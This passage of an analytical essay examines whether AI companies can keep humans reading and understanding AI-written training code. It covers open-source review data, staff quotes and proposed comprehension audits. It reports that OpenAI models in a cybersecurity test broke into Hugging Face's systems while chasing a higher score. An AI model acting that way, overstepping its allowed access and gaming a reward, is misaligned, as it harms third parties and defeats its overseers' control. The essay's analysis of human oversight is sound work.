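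Competition adds to the pressure to skip reading pipelines. Suppose two rival companies each get a payoff of 10 if both read their pipelines carefully and 8 if both skip the reading. If only one skips, it gets 12 and the other gets 7. Each company is better off skipping, whether its rival reads (12 instead of 10) or skips (8 instead of 7). So both skip and get 8, although both would have preferred the 10 they would get if both read.

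An outside check makes reading the better choice in both cases if the expected penalty for skipping is more than 2. An auditor with a 50% chance of noticing a skip would need to impose a penalty of more than 4.

The example assumes that reading is a net loss for the company that does it. But reading also catches bugs that would have made the company's own model worse, and if it catches enough of them, the company has no reason to skip it. Nobody has measured how often reading catches such bugs in a training pipeline, so a company can't easily tell whether it gains or loses overall, though it can measure the delay to the day.

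New competitors may care less about the rule than established ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges 'extreme caution' with pace of AI* (2026) reports that Recursive Superintelligence, a company trying to build AI that improves itself, raised $650 million. A company that makes its people read everything would be competing with start-ups that may not have promised to do the same.

### Review in open-source AI projects

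AI companies do not publish their review records, but many AI projects develop their code in public. Bodkin and colleagues collected merged pull requests from 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organisations that build AI. They compared those merged in the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use, with those merged from October 2025 to June 2026.

The share of changes that at least one person other than the author formally reviewed hardly moved. It was 77% to 78% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026 for changes with no detected AI use. Reviewers' comments on specific lines of code became much sparser, though. The last two rows of this table follow from the monthly totals:

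| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no detected AI use | June 2026, detected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Compared with early 2024 | 100% | 46% | 36% |
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The number of comments relative to the size of changes dropped mostly because the changes got larger. Reviewers made about a quarter fewer comments on each change, while the changes grew by 65% in one group and more than doubled in the other. In June 2026, a reviewer left about one comment per change, whether or not an AI system had visibly helped write it.

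A company that reported only its review rate would therefore have seen no problem. We would expect this pattern if the rule were weakening because reviewers read less carefully and changes grew larger.

Comments are an imperfect measure of how closely reviewers read. A reviewer can read a change closely and have nothing to say, or can ask an AI system about it in private. Automated reviewers may now make the style comments that people used to make. The line counts also include generated files, which people have little reason to read, although Bodkin and colleagues capped each change at 20,000 lines.

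It is also hard to say how much of the decline AI caused. The researchers could detect AI use only when a tool left a trace, such as a signature in the commit record. They found traces in about 17% of changes by the last quarter, so the group with no detected AI use probably includes a lot of AI-written code. By October 2025, when traces appeared in only about 3% of changes, comments per line in that group had already fallen to 72% of the early level. Either undetected AI use was common by then, or something else was also reducing comments.

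Among 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, comments per line fell to 52% of the early level for changes without detected AI use and 36% for changes with it, so new projects do not explain the drop. Changes with detected AI use were also less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the researchers weight projects by number of contributors instead of number of pull requests, so a few busy projects may account for it.

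The review rate did fall for accounts that submit changes in bulk. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that had at least 300 changes merged in a single quarter, usually a sign of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and about 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, the accounts' share of all merged changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%. In repositories active throughout, the review rate fell much less, to about 40%. An AI company with thousands of agents probably resembles these accounts more than it resembles a project where each person submits a few changes a week.

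Open-source projects have volunteers, no shared deadline and little money at stake, so we can't infer from these figures what happens inside a frontier company. But human comments also became rarer at the software company that doubled its output.

### What people at the AI companies say

Daniel Selsam, who works on pretraining methods at OpenAI, writes in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026) that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research that models do. In a passage that Bodkin and colleagues quote, he says he barely looks at raw code himself. Selsam wrote the statement to warn about AI, so he had a reason to stress the danger, but he was also describing his own habits.

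Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, suggests this happened quickly. According to Bodkin and colleagues, he wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask a second copy of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to read what the first one produced. He thought people had still been reading the code about one model generation earlier.

In June 2026, Boris Cherny of Anthropic said that code review had become the bottleneck once Claude wrote the code. *The head of Claude Code hasn't 'written a line of code'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by having several copies of Claude, each with a different role, review a pull request together. Cherny says they catch "pretty much every bug". A person still approves the change. Cherny does not say in that article that he has stopped reading code, though *The Man Behind Anthropic's Claude Code Hasn't Written a Line of Code* (Shibu,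 2026) describes him reviewing summaries of changes.

He described one kind of automated work more specifically in Anthropic's *Office Hours*, a recorded conversation with engineers from the financial technology company Ramp. Claude sets up a product experiment, submits the code, checks the results over the following weeks and submits another change to release the winning version. "I stamped the pull request, but the rest was just Claude," he says. A company's records would show that a human approved that change. This may be reasonable for a button on a website, but approving a data filter the same way would satisfy a requirement for human approval without anyone understanding the filter.

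Ramp's chief technology officer, Rahul Sengottuvelu, described a stricter rule for code he hadn't read. He looked for a place where he could measure whether the code worked and a bug could do little damage, and chose Ramp's internal testing system. The new code ran beside the old for a few weeks so he could compare them. In a training pipeline, his rule would exempt much the same code as tests against a reference implementation would. For example, it would exempt a fast data loader but not a new grader.

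A survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, suggests that ordinary software teams are in between (Kerner 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*). Of the 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. Yet 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests.

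Other survey answers are consistent with the ways a rule can weaken. Two-thirds said pull requests had grown, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% had clearly defined review standards that they applied consistently. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it benefits if human review looks overwhelmed. That interest explains the 82% less easily, because the figure suggests most teams haven't given up on reading.

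When an agent writes the code, another agent reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents would hold the person who requested the change accountable and 14% the person who approved it. Approvers who expect no blame have less reason to read the code carefully.

### Have earlier promises held?

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That pledge was more demanding than a readability requirement. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic made the change publicly, so this is not an example of a rule quietly weakening. But the new condition matches the two-company example,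 where holding back while a rival doesn't is the worst result.

A readability requirement might survive pressure that a pause pledge did not, because stopping development could cost a company far more than reading its graders.

A closer precedent is the informal norm against training techniques that make models more capable but less understandable. Lovely (2026) writes in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* that AI companies had mostly kept to it. Lovely, a critic of the industry, also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI broke the norm with Astra. If the report is right, the norm held while companies had little to gain from breaking it and failed once a technique offered a large enough improvement. A ban on unreadable parts of a pipeline would come under the same pressure if, for example, a learned update rule turned out to be much better than anything written by hand.

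There is also pressure to keep the requirement, partly because unread code takes a lot of work to maintain. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a study by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. Managers rated AI-written code above their own staff's code in review, but it caused nearly twice as many critical problems in production. The engineers who keep services running reported spending up to a third of their week sorting out and rewriting it.

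Something similar happens inside OpenAI. The online publication Every reports that staff across the company now use AI to build systems that depend on its shared data infrastructure. When the code fails, Tang's infrastructure team has to deal with it. "Nobody owns it anymore except us," Tang says.

These losses should encourage companies to keep code readable, but they fall on people other than those who skipped the reading. A researcher can save an afternoon by shipping an unread script that takes up a day of another team's time the next month. A company could correct this by making each team maintain the code it submits. The losses also come mostly from code that fails visibly, so they give companies less reason to look for problems like a subtly flawed grader.

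In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* describes the models as treating every obstacle to a higher score as a problem to solve. It also quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objects to calling the models "rogue" and blames faulty reward functions. If she is right, people might have found the fault by reading how the test awarded its score, and a legibility requirement would cover that work.

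OpenAI afterwards paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in a September post that he expects and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. By 12 September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were also calling for a slower pace, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

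Companies will therefore sometimes accept a delay. OpenAI paused for two weeks, as long as the final review considered earlier, while competing hard. But it did so after a public break-in. A legibility requirement would have to hold through months when nothing had gone wrong, and nobody would see the flaws it kept out of models. The incidents have also led companies mainly to improve monitoring and isolation rather than human reading.

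### An oral examination for research teams

If the review record can still look good while understanding declines, someone has to test the understanding directly. Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit to do this, similar to the oral examination at the end of a doctorate.

Independent auditors pick a contribution, such as a new training recipe, and study its code, experiments and design notes without telling the team. They then call a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. The people responsible explain what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use software to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. The auditors ask follow-up questions and judge what the team understood when it approved the work, so last-minute study shouldn't count.

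At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important part of the contribution, but no one has to know everything. The auditors expect the team to thoroughly understand how it designed and built the contribution, and to know the results well.

An invented case, drafted by an AI model and edited by Bodkin and colleagues, shows what such a meeting might find. A team has built a program, about 70% of it AI-written, that tries many training settings and automatically promotes the best resulting model. People have reviewed every pull request, and all the tests pass. In the audit, the team explains the design well. The auditor then asks what happens to a run that stops early, and the team lead says the program excludes it.

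The auditor asks to see the code, and an engineer finds that it fills in missing scores with the median of the finished runs. A crashed model could therefore beat a finished one on tests it never took. Nobody knows whether that has happened, and the team fails the audit.

An audit can end in a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for fixing smaller gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the company must stop developing the contribution and pause the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team shows that it has fixed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its permission to release anything. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. If the team postpones the meeting past the time limit, the work goes on hold as if it had failed.

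These audits would catch most of the ways in which a requirement weakens. Thin reading, oversized changes and approvals based on an AI review should all lead to questions that nobody can answer. Waivers and narrow scopes wouldn't help a team avoid those questions, because the auditors could choose any research or development work. Since people must answer without AI help, teams would also have a reason to have their agents write code that people can follow.

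An audit tests whether a team understands its work, not whether the work is good. In a second invented case, an engineer drops an unexplained test result for a weak reason but knows exactly what he did, and the team passes. A team could also pass with a data filter that it fully understands but that discards the wrong pages.

### How many audits would be enough?

Auditors can examine only a small sample. If a fraction f of contributions would fail an audit, and the auditors pick n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

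chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a quarter would fail, each audit has a 75% chance of finding nothing wrong. With 17 audits, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.75^17, or about 0.8%, so the auditors have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 as a modest budget for a quarter of a year. The number needed for the same 99% chance grows quickly as failures become rarer:

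| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits needed for a 50% chance | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

With a 5% failure rate, 17 audits would find a failure only 58% of the time. The calculation also assumes that auditors always recognise a failure. If they wrongly passed half of the teams that should fail, the 99% chance of finding a failure would drop to about 90%.

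Random audits can show that a company is losing its understanding, but they are a poor way to find a single bad grader. Suppose a company produces 1,000 contributions in a quarter, 250 of them would fail, and auditors examine 17 at random. On average, they would find about four failures and miss about 246. If only one contribution contained a dangerous flaw, the chance of picking it would be 1.7%. Bodkin and colleagues would therefore let auditors choose some of the work by its importance or by warning signs, such as output that triples while comments per line fall. Some audits should stay random so that auditors can track the failure rate over time.

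Comprehension audits seem to take little time compared with reading everything. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two full-time auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours. The company's staff would spend about 150 hours on it, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. These figures are projections, because nobody has yet run a comprehension audit at an AI company.

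Preparation would take up even more of teams' time. If staff expect questions about any part of their work, they will have to read more of it all the time, which brings back the delay from reading. The audit is meant to make them read more, but this means that 150 hours is a large underestimate of the time needed to pass. There is some evidence that people do respond this way. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more carefully.

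### Could pressure weaken the audits too?

Bodkin and colleagues accept that companies might gradually weaken the audits to stay ahead of their rivals. A company can influence how strict its auditors are if it pays them or can withdraw their access. There are few frontier companies and few people qualified to question them, so an auditor who fails one client may have trouble finding another. Auditors could also become too friendly with a team they see every week. The proposal includes rotating auditors, a board that watches for falling standards, and public reports, but a company that adopted these measures voluntarily could also drop them.

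A different objection is that people don't need to understand the work if AI reviewers are good enough. Cherny's account of Claude catching nearly every bug gives this some support. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate for this purpose, and that people should stay responsible until someone produces a strong safety case for removing them. Much of this argument depends on who has the burden of proof. As AI reviewers improve, a company that has to justify each hour people spend reading will drop the practice sooner than one that has to justify skipping it.

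Two auditors may also disagree about whether a hesitant answer shows ignorance or nerves, so the proposed pilot would count as successful only if auditors who graded separately agreed at least 90% of the time. A strict auditor could punish a team for explaining things badly. The proposal forbids using the results against individuals, partly to discourage cheating.

Legal mandates would deal with the competitive problem more directly, because they put the same cost on every company they cover:

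| | Company's own rule | Voluntary outside audits | Audits required by law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can set it aside? | Managers | The company, by ending the auditors' access | Lawmakers or a regulator |
| Do rivals face the same cost? | No | Only if they volunteer | Yes, if the law covers them |
| How might it weaken? | Less reading, more waivers | Auditors who want to keep the client | Narrow definitions, or a regulator without enough experts |

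Other industries already have legal tests of human knowledge. In the United States, for example, nuclear reactor operators must pass an examination to get a licence, and they can't skip it to save time. Bodkin and colleagues note that reactors, unlike AI models, follow well-understood principles. An examiner can write down what a reactor operator should know, but the right answers about a new training recipe may be known only inside the company that invented it.

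A law that spelled out legibility in detail would have another weakness, because companies could game a legal limit on complexity as easily as an internal one. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, one raised a similar worry about legal limits on automated AI research, saying that the more concrete such a limit becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to prevent. Audits avoid some of this problem because auditors can ask questions that no one wrote down in advance. A law could require audits and let the auditors choose what to ask.

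Laws are also slow to take effect. New York's frontier AI law, signed in March 2026, does not apply until January 2027. In six months, Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research and development to leading about a quarter of it. A mandate based on how people work when it is written could be out of date within a year.

Some people in the industry want mandates anyway. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks voluntary commitments may not be enough, and that companies' safety policies could eventually become widely mandated standards involving outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has asked governments to require this. Those evaluators could test whether staff understand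 the work, but neither company's promise includes such comprehension audits.
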